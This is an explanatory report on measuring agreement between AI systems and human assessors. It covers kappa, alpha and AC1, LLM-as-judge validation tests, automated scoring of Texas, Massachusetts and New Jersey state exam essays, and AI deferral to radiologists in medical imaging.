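Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people, or a person and a system, who have labelled the same cases. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of assessors, even if some skipped cases, and with either categories or scales. Its formula, $1 - D_o/D_e$, compares how much the assessors actually disagreed ($D_o$) with how much they would disagree by chance ($D_e$). For two people with no missing labels, alpha and kappa are usually close but not identical, because alpha pools everyone's labels to estimate chance agreement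 while kappa keeps each person's rates separate, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, states that the two are equal in this case.

### When one answer is rare

Among all the marketplace's listings, as opposed to reported ones, forbidden items are uncommon. A random sample of 1,000 might look like this:

| | Assessor allows | Assessor forbids |
|---|---|---|
| System allows | 920 | 30 |
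| System forbids | 30 | 20 |

Agreement is 94%, as before. But two people who each forbade a random 5% of listings would agree on 90.5% of all listings, because they would both allow nearly everything. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

The same thing happens in practice. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts for each of 14 political science tasks. When they looked for texts about fiscal policy, they agreed on 88% of the texts on average, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73. When they looked for texts about commercial issues, which were rare, they agreed on 90%, but alpha was only 0.37.

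Many researchers call this the kappa paradox and attribute it to the formula. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) presents Gwet's AC1 as an alternative. AC1 has the same form as kappa but, for two labels, replaces $p_e$ with $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average of the shares of listings that each of the two forbids. This term never exceeds 0.5 and shrinks as one label becomes dominant. Gwet reasons that people guess on only some cases and that very one-sided answers suggest little guessing. For the marketplace's table, AC1 is 0.93.

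Supporters argue that AC1 matches what users of a test see. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports four pairs of clinicians who agreed on 88–100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. For one pair, kappa was 0.57 and AC1 was 0.76. On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, which they admitted was arbitrary, 0.57 is "moderate" agreement and 0.76 is "substantial".

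Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1's term for chance agreement, $2\pi(1-\pi)$, is the probability that two unrelated raters with the same rates would disagree. AC1 can therefore be high even when the raters' answers are unrelated. In their example, two raters each answer "positive" 90% of the time and never both answer "negative" on the same case. They agree on 80% of cases, the lowest agreement possible at those rates, but AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

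The marketplace can test the measures on a useless system that allows every listing.

| | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real system, half of listings forbidden | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Real system, 5% forbidden | 94% | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| System that allows everything, 5% forbidden | 95% | 0 | 0.95 |

Percent agreement and AC1 are both higher for the useless system than for the real one. The marketplace uses the system to find forbidden listings, and the real system missed 30 of the 50 that the assessor found, so here the low kappa reflects its performance better than the high AC1, which is misleading.

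Comparing kappa across groups is misleading when the groups have different shares of forbidden listings. Suppose a system catches 90% of the listings an assessor forbids and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Kappa is 0.85 if half the listings are forbidden and 0.61 if 5% are, although the system's error rates are the same in both cases. A lower kappa for toys than for medicines may only mean that a smaller share of toys is forbidden.

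More data would not settle the dispute, because nobody observes chance agreement, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out. It is calculated from an assumption about how people would label if they weren't really agreeing, and kappa and AC1 make different assumptions. The paper also cites simulations in which AC1 varied less than kappa from sample to sample when one answer was rare. That stability is an advantage, but it is little help if AC1 doesn't measure what readers need to know. The marketplace should publish the four counts, so that readers can calculate any of these measures and see that the system caught 20 of 50.

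Small samples make the problem worse. With 100 listings in the same proportions, the system and the assessor would both forbid two, and each would forbid three that the other permitted. If the assessor changed one label to forbid a listing that only the system had forbidden, kappa would rise from 0.37 to 0.52.

In the extreme case, the sample contains no information about the rare answer. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although raters agreed for 13 of 14 models on one and all 14 on the other, and it prefers AC1 for that reason. But if both raters give all 14 models one identical score, kappa is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Neither those scores nor AC1 can show whether the raters would recognise a model that deserved a different score. The remedy is to sample more cases likely to have the rare answer, and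 weight them as the previous section describes.

### Comparing the system with a second person

Even a well-chosen measure of agreement needs a baseline, because some tasks are harder to agree on than others. The usual baseline is human–human agreement, the rate at which two people agree on the same cases.

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, asked two people to read 100 sets of three stories and say which of two stories in each set was closer to the third. GPT-5 agreed with the people 81% of the time, but the people agreed with each other only 86% of the time. With 100 sets, each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, which is too large to tell whether GPT-5 was any worse than a third reader. On the sets where GPT-5 reported maximum confidence, it agreed with the people 92.8% of the time. That figure shouldn't be compared with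 the 86%, because the people probably also agreed with each other more often on those sets.

Several other studies from 2026 found that AI judges agreed with people about as much as people agreed with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, an AI judge and people agreed on 86.7% of labels (kappa 0.71), while people agreed with each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). Nakamura and colleagues did the human labelling themselves and compared their labels with those of 13 models. On the seven tasks where the people agreed most, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the people's average was 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

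A system's agreement with individual assessors has to be compared with the assessors' agreement with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) measures an AI judge's agreement with the combined labels of five experts, then compares it with the agreement between pairs of experts. This favours the judge, because combining labels removes some of the experts' individual mistakes. Suppose there are two possible answers, and three assessors and a system are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Any two assessors agree on 82% of cases, but the system agrees with the assessors' majority on 88%. The system would seem better than the assessors, even though it is exactly as accurate as each of them. The paper also reports the fairer figures, in which individual experts agreed with the judge at a kappa of 0.66 to 0.88.

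Other AI judges agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese dataset for testing search systems, had people and language models rate how relevant documents were. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.55 to 0.73 between people and 0.32 to 0.53 between models and people. The models agreed with each other far more, at 0.63 to 0.91, though some of those pairs were the same model with two different prompts. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation and grammar in many languages, three AI judges had an alpha of 0.82 among themselves, compared with 0.69 for three people. If an organisation checks one model with another, high agreement may therefore come from tendencies the models share.

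An average can also hide tasks where the judge fails. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median kappa of 0.78 between AI judges and experts across ten studies. One of the judges it covers, Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts but 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on chatbots' replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges had an overall kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. A safety team that relied on the overall figure would trust the vote even on criteria where it agreed much less with clinicians.

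### Agreement is not accuracy

A system can agree with an assessor as often as another assessor would because it makes the same mistakes they do. Suppose that 80 of the marketplace's 1,000 sampled listings are counterfeits so convincing that every assessor allows them. Each assessor also makes 20 other mistakes, none on a listing that another assessor gets wrong. One system learned from the assessors' past labels and also allows the counterfeits, while a second system recognises them. Each system also makes 20 other mistakes that no assessor shares.

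| | Agreement with an assessor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A second assessor | 96% | 90% |
| System with the same blind spot | 96% | 90% |
| System that recognises the counterfeits | 88% | 98% |

The second system makes a fifth as many mistakes as the first. But when each system's agreement with people is compared with people's agreement with each other, the first rates as good as a person and the second clearly worse. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't fix this, because shared mistakes are not due to chance.

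Agreement between assessors is also a misleading standard when it is too low. Assessors with no training or vague instructions often disagree, and a poor system can match them. Nakamura and colleagues chose not to train or discuss cases before labelling, so that people and models would have the same information. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more, so their results show models matching careful but untrained readers. James warns against the opposite error of treating human agreement as the highest level a system can reach. People disagree partly because of careless slips, and a system that avoids these can agree with the majority more often than any individual does.

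### What causes a disagreement?

To estimate accuracy from agreement, someone has to examine the disagreements. Nakamura and colleagues name three possible explanations for a disagreement: the model is wrong, the person is wrong, or the text and the rule allow more than one reading. Splitting the third in two is useful because a better rule can settle some of these cases but not all.

| Adjudicator's finding | Example | What the marketplace should do |
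|---|---|---|
| System error | The system forbids a toy pistol, though the rules allow toys | Look for similar listings and correct the system |
| Assessor error | The assessor overlooks a line saying that the tablets need a prescription | Correct the assessor's label |
| Unclear rule | The rules ban weapons but don't mention pepper spray | Rewrite the rule and have people judge the listings again |
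| Real ambiguity | The rules ban medical claims, and a tea promises "restful nights" | Record that either label is defensible |

The adjudicator should be an expert in the rules and see both labels without knowing which came from the system. It also helps if the adjudicator records which rule decided the case, because if they can't point to one, the rules are probably unclear.

Suppose the adjudicator examines the 60 disagreements in the marketplace's sample and finds 25 system errors, 15 assessor errors, 12 cases of unclear rules and 8 ambiguous listings. The system's errors then make up between 2.5% and 4.5% of the sample, depending on whether the 20 unclear or ambiguous cases count against it. Nakamura and colleagues propose the same kind of range for estimating how common a topic is, counting every ambiguous text as off the topic for the lower figure and as on it for the upper. The marketplace's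 range omits mistakes that the system and the assessor both made, so the adjudicator also needs to check some of the agreements.

Unclear rules can cause a large share of disagreements. In one task, Nakamura and colleagues labelled texts by whether they dealt with an adversary's domestic politics, and their alpha was 0.27. After they wrote clearer definitions, with guidance for mixed cases, and labelled the same texts again, alpha rose to 0.64. Some of that gain may have come from having written the new rules and seen the texts before. But several models had neither advantage, and their agreement with people also rose, to between 0.54 and 0.64. Agreement fell for two small, older models, perhaps because they handled the longer instructions poorly.

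It is harder to show that a case is ambiguous. On the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the models agreed with one person about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66% when they didn't. The models also disagreed among themselves much more on texts that divided people. Nakamura and colleagues take this as a sign that the texts or rules are ambiguous and that human labels should not automatically take precedence. However, difficult texts with a definite right answer would produce the same pattern, because both people and models would get them wrong more often. The pattern is a good reason to send such cases to an expert, who may find that one side was mistaken.

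### The alternative annotator test

An organisation that wants to replace some of its assessors with a model needs a yes-or-no answer, which a kappa of 0.7 doesn't provide. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test of whether a model represents a group of people at least as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three people, who usually have to label the same 50 to 100 cases.

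The test leaves out one person at a time. For each case, it scores how well the model's label matches those of the remaining people, and does the same for the person left out. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of cases on which the model does at least as well as that person, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats the person if a statistical test shows that

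$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model being cheaper. After a correction for making several comparisons, the model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose three trained assessors label 100 listings. Compared with the first assessor, the model matches the other two better on 8 listings, worse on 12 and equally well on 80. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.88 and $\rho^h$ is 0.92. With the recommended allowance of 0.15 for trained staff, the model beats this assessor. With an allowance of 0.10, it doesn't, because when the measured gap on 100 listings is 0.04, the true gap could easily be 0.10. "Beats" therefore means "is not worse by as much as the allowance".

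Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results varied within datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on features of colour but struggled with features of shape. With an allowance below 0.05, every model failed on nearly every dataset, and above 0.3 almost all passed. The recommended allowance is largest for experts, at 0.20, because their time costs the most. A hospital might reasonably want the smallest allowance for experts instead, since a small loss of quality can matter most where it employs them.

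*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every case, which crowdsourced labels rarely meet. Its version of the test repeatedly draws three human labels per case, replaces one with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the test shows that disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha, grows by less than 10%. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed labels must have an alpha reliably above 0.56.

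Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. This rose to 95, or 47%, when each model used its best prompting method, though trying up to five methods gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. All the models passed at judging opinions in restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. People had an alpha of 0.90 on that dataset, and substituting even the best model's label cut it to 0.61. About 100 cases were usually enough.

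Passing the test means little if the people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. It was 0.04 for people's preferences between AI-generated videos.

One dataset, made up of small photographs with known right answers, allowed a check of whether passing indicates accuracy. People identified the photographs correctly 94% of the time on average. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as people, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but people are very good at recognising everyday objects, so the result gives little evidence about tasks like spotting the convincing counterfeits, where most people make the same mistake. Omar and colleagues note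 that errors shared by people and models are a limitation of every test based on human labels.

### What if the system is better than its assessors?

As a system improves, assessors' mistakes cause a larger share of its disagreements with them. Suppose assessors are right 90% of the time, there are two possible labels, and errors are independent. The assessor is wrong in 31% of disagreements if the system is right 80% of the time, and in 84% if the system is right 98% of the time. Even a perfect system would agree with these assessors only 90% of the time, and tuning it to agree more often would train it to repeat their mistakes.

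The original alternative annotator test has the same limit. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the task is choosing among labels, the best possible judge under this test always gives the annotators' majority answer. A system would therefore score lower for being right where the majority was wrong. They recommend using known right answers to show that a model outperforms people.

This is already a practical problem for some groups of assessors. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 online workers to label some of the texts. The workers agreed with the three researchers less than recent models did, so the workers' labels would have been a poor standard for judging those models.

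One reply is to use better experts. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of the test for when only one trusted expert is available. The expert's labels serve as the right answers, and the test compares how well the model and less expert people match them. This makes the standard more accurate, but it costs more per case and relies heavily on one person's judgement. The test also fails if the model becomes better than the expert.

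Outcomes can sometimes replace assessors' opinions as a check on the system. If a builder opens the ceiling and finds a burst pipe, the home insurer learns whether its system was right to pay. But outcomes arrive late and often only for some decisions. The marketplace hears from buyers about counterfeits it allowed, but nobody buys the genuine items it wrongly blocked, so buyers' complaints reveal only one kind of error. Sending a random sample of both allowed and blocked items to a laboratory would avoid this bias, but it would cost money.

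On other tasks, anyone can check an answer without being able to produce it. Omar and colleagues contrast tasks that depend on human judgement with tasks such as checking whether code runs or whether a mathematics answer is correct. Tests can show that a program works even if no assessor could have written it, but they cover only what their author thought to test.

None of these replies applies when people's judgement defines the right answer, as when a company wants to know which of two responses its customers prefer. A system can't be more right than customers about their own preferences, but it can predict the majority's choice better than one customer does. In 49 of the 71 combinations that passed Omar and colleagues' test, replacing a person's label with the model's raised the group's agreement. Such a system has to be measured against labels from more people per case, because a single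 assessor's label is too noisy.

Assessors who are less accurate than the system can still help detect changes. If the system that recognises counterfeits normally agrees with assessors on 88% of listings but the rate drops to 80%, something has changed in the system, the listings or the assessors. An expert can then examine the new disagreements to find out which.

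## What have state exam programmes that use both methods found?

Texas, Massachusetts and New Jersey use software to score most of the essays in their school exams, and people to score doubtful essays and check the software. Texas has published the most detailed results. In 2023 it redesigned its exam, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), to include six to seven times as many written answers, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*. Scoring them all by hand would have cost up to $20 million more a year. Texas began automated scoring that December and hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers than the about 15,000 it had used before.

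The scoring engine, made by the testing company Cambium Assessment, predicts the score a person would give an answer. It is not a chatbot, and it bases its prediction on measures of the answer's meaning and writing quality, such as spelling and sentence variety.

### How Texas divides the scoring

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers the reading and writing exams of April 2024, when students in grades 3 to 10 wrote 9,690,388 short answers and essays. An automated scoring engine scored all of them. People also scored about 28%, and for those responses the human score replaced the engine's.

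| Why a person scored the answer | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| Unusual words or scores | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Total | 27.8% | 29.2% |

The scorers did not see the engine's score, so the random sample was a blind dual assessment. A second person also scored every essay and about a quarter of the short answers that went to people, so Texas could measure agreement between human scorers on the same material.

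The confidence score comes from a separate model that predicts the engine's mistakes, much like the one Bachar and colleagues built for content moderation. It uses probit regression, which estimates the chance that the engine's score matches the final human score as

$$P(\text{match}) = \Phi(b + w^\top f).$$

Here $f$ describes the pattern of the engine's outputs, and the model learns $w$ and $b$ from answers that people have scored. The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. Texas converts the result to a percentile and sends answers below the 10th percentile to human scorers. These answers are often on the border between two scores, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

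Texas escalated over 16% of answers, rather than the roughly 10% expected from a threshold at the 10th percentile, because it used two versions of the engine and sent an answer to a person if either version had low confidence in it. The original version, trained on earlier trials of the questions, scored answers as they arrived. A few days after the exams ended, Cambium retrained the engine on part of the random sample, so that it reflected how students had written that spring, and rescored all the answers. If each version flags 10% of answers and both flag the same 4%, the total is 16%.

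On the grade 7 essay, 24.3% of answers went to people because of low confidence. Two versions that each flagged a tenth of answers would have sent at most 20%, so at least one must have flagged more than a tenth. Cambium had set the percentiles using answers held back from training, and the retrained version had only 785 of these for that essay. The agency is considering using only the final version's confidence in future.

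The random sample leaves out answers that the engine automatically scores as zero. These are blank answers, refusals, answers mostly in Spanish, very short answers and essays copied mainly from the exam paper, and no person reads them. They made up about 10% of essays, or some 320,000, and almost 16% in grade 3. Most of the zeros are easy to justify, and nearly half were for essays of eight words or fewer. But 3.9% of all essays received a zero for copying, and the random sample cannot show how often a person would have given them some credit.

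### Agreement on random and doubtful answers

The table gives the share of answers that received exactly the same score, averaged over the questions. The essay figures compare single scores for ideas (0 to 3) and for conventions such as grammar and spelling (0 to 2). For each, the engine has two models, each trained to predict the scores given by one of the two scorers, and the table averages their results.

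| | Random: two people | Random: engine and person | Low confidence: two people | Low confidence: engine and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-point short answers | 93.9% | 95.7% | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| Two-point short answers | 75.8% | 78.5% | 69.4% | 60.4% |
| All short answers | 84.8% | 87.1% | 78.9% | 72.5% |
| Essays | 66.5% | 68.5% | 54.9% | 53.8% |

In a random sample of short answers, the engine agreed with a person slightly more often than a second person did. On low-confidence answers, the engine's agreement was about 15 points lower and people's was only 6 points lower, so the confidence score identified answers that were hard for everyone but especially for the engine. Escalating these left answers on which the engine agreed with people more often. If about 18% of the random sample also had low confidence, the engine matched people on roughly 90% of the other short answers, compared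 with 87% overall.

The figures for the random sample slightly overstate the engine's performance, because it was trained on about a quarter of those short answers and 15% of the essays. It did equally well on short answers held back from training, at 87.8%. But two scorers had agreed on most of the answers available for retraining, so those answers were probably easier than average.

On low-confidence short answers, two people agreed on the score about six percentage points more often than the engine and a person did. Texas escalated about a million such answers, so the gain comes to roughly 68,000 more matching scores. The gain varied greatly between questions. On a one-point question in grade 9, the engine matched people on 95.1% of low-confidence answers and people matched each other on 94.6%, so 75,000 human scores brought no measurable gain in agreement. On a two-point question in grade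 10, the engine matched people on 59.6% and people matched each other on 76.6%.

Because the threshold is a percentile, Texas sent the same share of answers to people for low confidence on each question, 15.6%. It could improve its scores at no extra cost by escalating fewer answers to the grade 9 question and more to the grade 10 one. It could also stop sending people answers that contain mostly unfamiliar words, which the agency says it may do. Expert scorers read about 65,000 of these answers and gave 97% to 100% of them a zero, depending on the question.

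The flag for unusual scores was more useful. It marks, for example, essays on which the engine's two models differ by more than a point and very short essays that received a good score. Experts gave the flagged essays nearly the full range of scores.

### What does a human score add on essays?

On low-confidence essays, two people gave the same score 54.9% of the time, hardly more often than the engine and a person did. Having one person score these essays instead of the engine would therefore barely improve agreement with another person.

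Texas has two people score each essay and adds their scores to give a total out of 6 for ideas and 4 for conventions. If the two scores differ by more than a point, Texas doubles an expert's score and uses that instead. Adding two scores cancels some of each scorer's random error, but the engine also adds two predictions. Each essay had only one pair of scorers, so the results do not show how often a different pair would have reached the same total. Texas could measure this by having two separate pairs score the same few thousand essays.

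Human scores help more clearly when the engine is consistently too strict or too generous. On low-confidence grade 9 essays, the engine gave an average of 1.83 out of 4 for conventions, while people gave 2.27. On grade 4 essays, it gave an average of 2.52 out of 6 for ideas, while people gave 2.09. Random differences between scorers tend to cancel out over a whole school, but an engine that is almost half a point too strict lowers scores at every school. People can share a bias too, because they all receive the same training.

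### The industry's cut-offs

Texas judged the engine by limits common in the testing industry. Two come from a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer, and the limit for exact agreement comes from PARCC, a group of states that developed shared exams.

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | No more than 5.25 points below human–human agreement |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | No more than 0.10 below the human–human figure, or at least 0.70 for essay totals |
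| Standardised mean difference | Between −0.15 and 0.15 |

The standardised mean difference shows whether the engine is stricter or more generous than people on average:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{mean human score} - \text{mean engine score}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}.$$

All 24 questions met the limits on the random sample. A two-point question in grade 3 came closest to failing on average scores, with a difference of −0.13. The engine's average score was 0.91 and people's was 0.81, mainly because people gave a zero to 39% of the answers and the engine to 34%. On the low-confidence sample, most short-answer questions missed at least one limit, as expected, since those answers were chosen because the engine was likely to get them wrong.

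These limits are easier to meet when people disagree with each other more often. On a two-point question in grade 4, two people gave the same score only 67.9% of the time, so the engine could have matched people on fewer than 63% of answers and still passed. The limits also apply to averages over tens of thousands of answers, so a serious fault that affects a few hundred of them would not make the engine fail.

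The agency found little difference between groups of students when it compared girls and boys, Black, Latino and white students, students from poorer families, and students still learning English. Every essay and one-point question met the limits for every group. Only the two-point question in grade 10 missed a limit, for boys and for students learning English, where the engine agreed with people 5.5 and 5.8 percentage points less often, respectively, than people agreed with each other.

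The engine matched people's scores for ideas on 57.3% of essays by students learning English, compared with 50.8% of essays by white students. This may be because more of the English learners' essays received a zero, which is easier to agree on. Weighted kappa, which depends less on exact matches, was 0.87 for both groups. The results are reassuring for the groups that Texas measured, but they leave out the automatic zeros and cannot show how the engine scores students with an unusual style.

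### Dallas asks for a second opinion

School districts can ask for a person to rescore an answer. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the district submitted more than 4,600 answers in 2024, and about 43% received a higher score. In 2025 it submitted 5,420 tests, and 35% received a higher score. At one high school, seven students who had failed their English exam passed after rescoring.

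*STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that statewide requests to rescore reading exams rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 scores, or about 21% of those submitted. Dallas's figure for 2024 is higher than the state's total, so it must count something broader, such as individual answers or other exams.

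Districts choose which tests to submit, and they choose those whose scores seem too low, so these results don't show that the engine underscores a fifth or a third of all students. Districts also have to pay $50 for each test that does not improve, so Dallas's 2025 requests would have cost it about $176,000. The agency told another district that districts usually appeal only when a change is reasonably likely.

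Rescoring also cannot lower a score, so it corrects only the errors that hurt students and would make even an unbiased engine look too strict. In the 2024 random sample, the engine's total for ideas differed from people's on about 46% of essays, though its average was very close to theirs. If people gave the higher score in half of those cases, rescoring a random batch under the same rule would raise the ideas score on about 23% of essays. The statewide rates of 28% in 2025 and 21% in 2026 are fairly close to this, although some requests are for short answers, where differences are less common.

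A higher score after rescoring also does not prove that the first score was wrong. Several districts had sued the state over its exams and ratings, partly because of automated scoring. An appeals court ruled against them in July 2025, observing that rescoring shows whether an engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. Two people would often have disagreed too, as the low-confidence essays show.

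Menchaca reports that people had originally given 42% of the scores that were raised in 2026, and computers 58%. People scored only 28% of answers in 2024, so if their share was similar in 2026, their scores were more likely than computers' scores to be raised. People receive the hardest answers, so this does not mean they are worse scorers. But it supports the agency's argument that scores vary because writing is difficult for both people and computers to judge.

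The grade 3 results are harder to explain by selection. Of about 450 grade 3 tests that Dallas submitted in 2025, 85% received higher scores, and nearly 40% rose by at least 4 points out of 10. Only about 30% of the other tests the district submitted received higher scores, although the same fee and the same rule against lowering scores applied. Statewide, scores rose on around 70% of the grade 3 tests submitted. Selection could explain this only if districts had chosen their grade 3 tests much more carefully than the others. A problem with the engine, or with one question, seems at least as likely.

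The 2024 report contains no clear warning of it. On that year's grade 3 essay, the engine was 0.15 points stricter than people on conventions and 0.06 points more generous on ideas. However, it gave full marks for conventions to only 9% of essays, while people gave them to 16%. The random sample from 2025 should show whether the engine was too strict that year, but Texas does not appear to have published a similar report on it.

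### Rescoring near the pass mark

Texas has since added a rule based on stakes. Since December 2025, the state has automatically rescored essays when a student is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). State law does not require this until the 2027–28 school year (Texas Education Agency, *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*).

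The rule makes sense, because a one-point error matters most to a student who has narrowly missed passing. It also helps students whose schools would not pay for an appeal. The principal of the Dallas high school doubted that families there, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 on one.

But the check covers only scores below the pass mark, so a student who passed by a point because the engine scored too high gets no second reading. More students will therefore pass than before, even if the engine scores too high as often as too low, and Texas should take this into account when comparing pass rates with earlier years.

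### The fault in Massachusetts

In Massachusetts, an automated scoring engine gives the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8, and people check 10% of them, according to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a page from the state's education department. In grade 10, a person and the engine both score every essay. Essays that the engine cannot score also go to people.

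*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com article, reports that the engine gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of some 750,000 essays in 2025. The state learned of the fault in July, when a teacher at a Lowell elementary school noticed that students' scores did not match their essays. A district official reread three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and the official gave it a 6.

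The teacher could spot the fault because Massachusetts sends preliminary results to districts and gives them time to report problems. Cognia, the company that runs the scoring, then had the affected essays rescored. The state said the fault affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average almost ten per district.

If people had checked a random 10% of essays, they would have read about 140 of the faulty ones, and almost certainly between 110 and 170. The reason the check did not raise an alarm is not public. The state has described the cause of the fault only as a "temporary technical issue", and has not said whether the check was random, how large a disagreement leads to an investigation, or whether people checked the essays before or after the fault occurred. If the engine scored the essays correctly and something changed the scores later,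 comparing the engine with people at the time of scoring would not have revealed the fault.

Alternatively, the sample may have included the errors, but too few to noticeably change the average. Suppose people normally give a different score from the engine on 40% of essays. In a sample of 75,000, the 140 faulty essays would raise this to about 40.1%, while chance alone could easily move it by 0.3 points. Doubling the sample would not help much, because the fault would still add only 0.1 points.

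Breaking the same data into smaller pieces could have revealed the fault. If all the faulty essays were among 15,000 that the engine scored on one day, disagreement among the roughly 1,500 that people checked would have risen from 40% to about 46%, well above the usual limit on a control chart. The number of very large disagreements would also have stood out. If the engine and a person normally differ by four or more points on one essay in a thousand, the sample would contain about 75 such cases, and the fault would add another 70.

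The Lowell official suggested that checking 10% of essays may not be enough for high-stakes exams. This is right if the aim is to correct individual scores, since a 10% check leaves about 1,260 of the 1,400 wrongly scored essays unread by a person. But detecting a fault depends more on how the state analyses the disagreements it already has between human and AI scores.

### New Jersey's new system

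New Jersey has changed the role of people in scoring several times. Around 2016, a person and an engine began scoring every piece of writing, and a second person scored it if their scores differed widely, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. By 2025, the engine alone scored about 90% of essays.

In spring 2026 the state introduced new exams from Cambium, whose questions adapt to a student's earlier answers. Cambium trained the scoring engine on human-scored practice tests from the previous autumn. The system flags "unusual" or "borderline" answers for people to score, and Cambium's proposal assumed that people would score 25% of all answers, close to the share in Texas. If that assumption holds, people now score more of the writing than they did the year before, although much of the public debate has been about the growing use of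 AI.

The head of the state's largest teachers' union wants a person to recheck the writing of any student who fails. This resembles Texas's rule for near misses but would cost more, because it would also cover students who failed by a wide margin, whose results one essay is unlikely to change.

We can learn little about the scoring from New Jersey's first results. Chalkbeat's *Fewer than half of NJ third graders meet reading standards* (2026) reports preliminary results from September. Chalkbeat's *State test scores for Newark are out* (2026) reports that English scores fell and maths scores rose in Newark, the state's largest city. The engine scores writing only in the English exams, but the fall in English scores is weak evidence against it because the exams also changed, which makes comparisons with earlier years unreliable. New Jersey also does not appear to have published how often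 the engine and people agreed on random or flagged answers.

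## What have studies in medical imaging found?

Texas can check its scoring engine only against people's scores, but in medical imaging a biopsy or a later diagnosis can often show whether the AI or the radiologist was right. Researchers have studied three ways of dividing the work between them. The AI can decide the clear cases by itself and leave the rest to radiologists. It can give every scan a risk score that determines whether one or two radiologists read it. Or it can show a radiologist its reading with a warning about how reliable that reading is.

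### How CoDoC learns when to defer

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, an early system for deciding which scans an AI can handle alone. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023.

CoDoC works on top of an existing AI model that scores each scan from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), and it doesn't use the scans themselves. It learns from past cases for which it has the AI's score, the clinicians' decision, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. This is a kind of learning to defer, but it leaves the diagnostic model unchanged, because hospitals often can't modify a commercial product.

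Suppose an AI model calls mammograms clear if they score below 0.5. Of 1,000 past mammograms that scored about 0.3, ten were from women with cancer. Radiologists called back six of these women for more tests, along with 30 healthy women. Sending such mammograms to radiologists therefore finds six cancers that the AI would miss, with five false alarms for each. Of 2,000 mammograms that scored about 0.05, only one was from a woman with cancer. Radiologists called her back along with 60 healthy women, so sending them these mammograms causes 60 false alarms for the one cancer it finds.

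If the hospital accepts $w$ false alarms for each extra cancer it finds, the advantage of deferring at a score $z$ below the cut-off is

$$A(z) = w\,P(\text{cancer, called back} \mid z) - P(\text{healthy, called back} \mid z).$$

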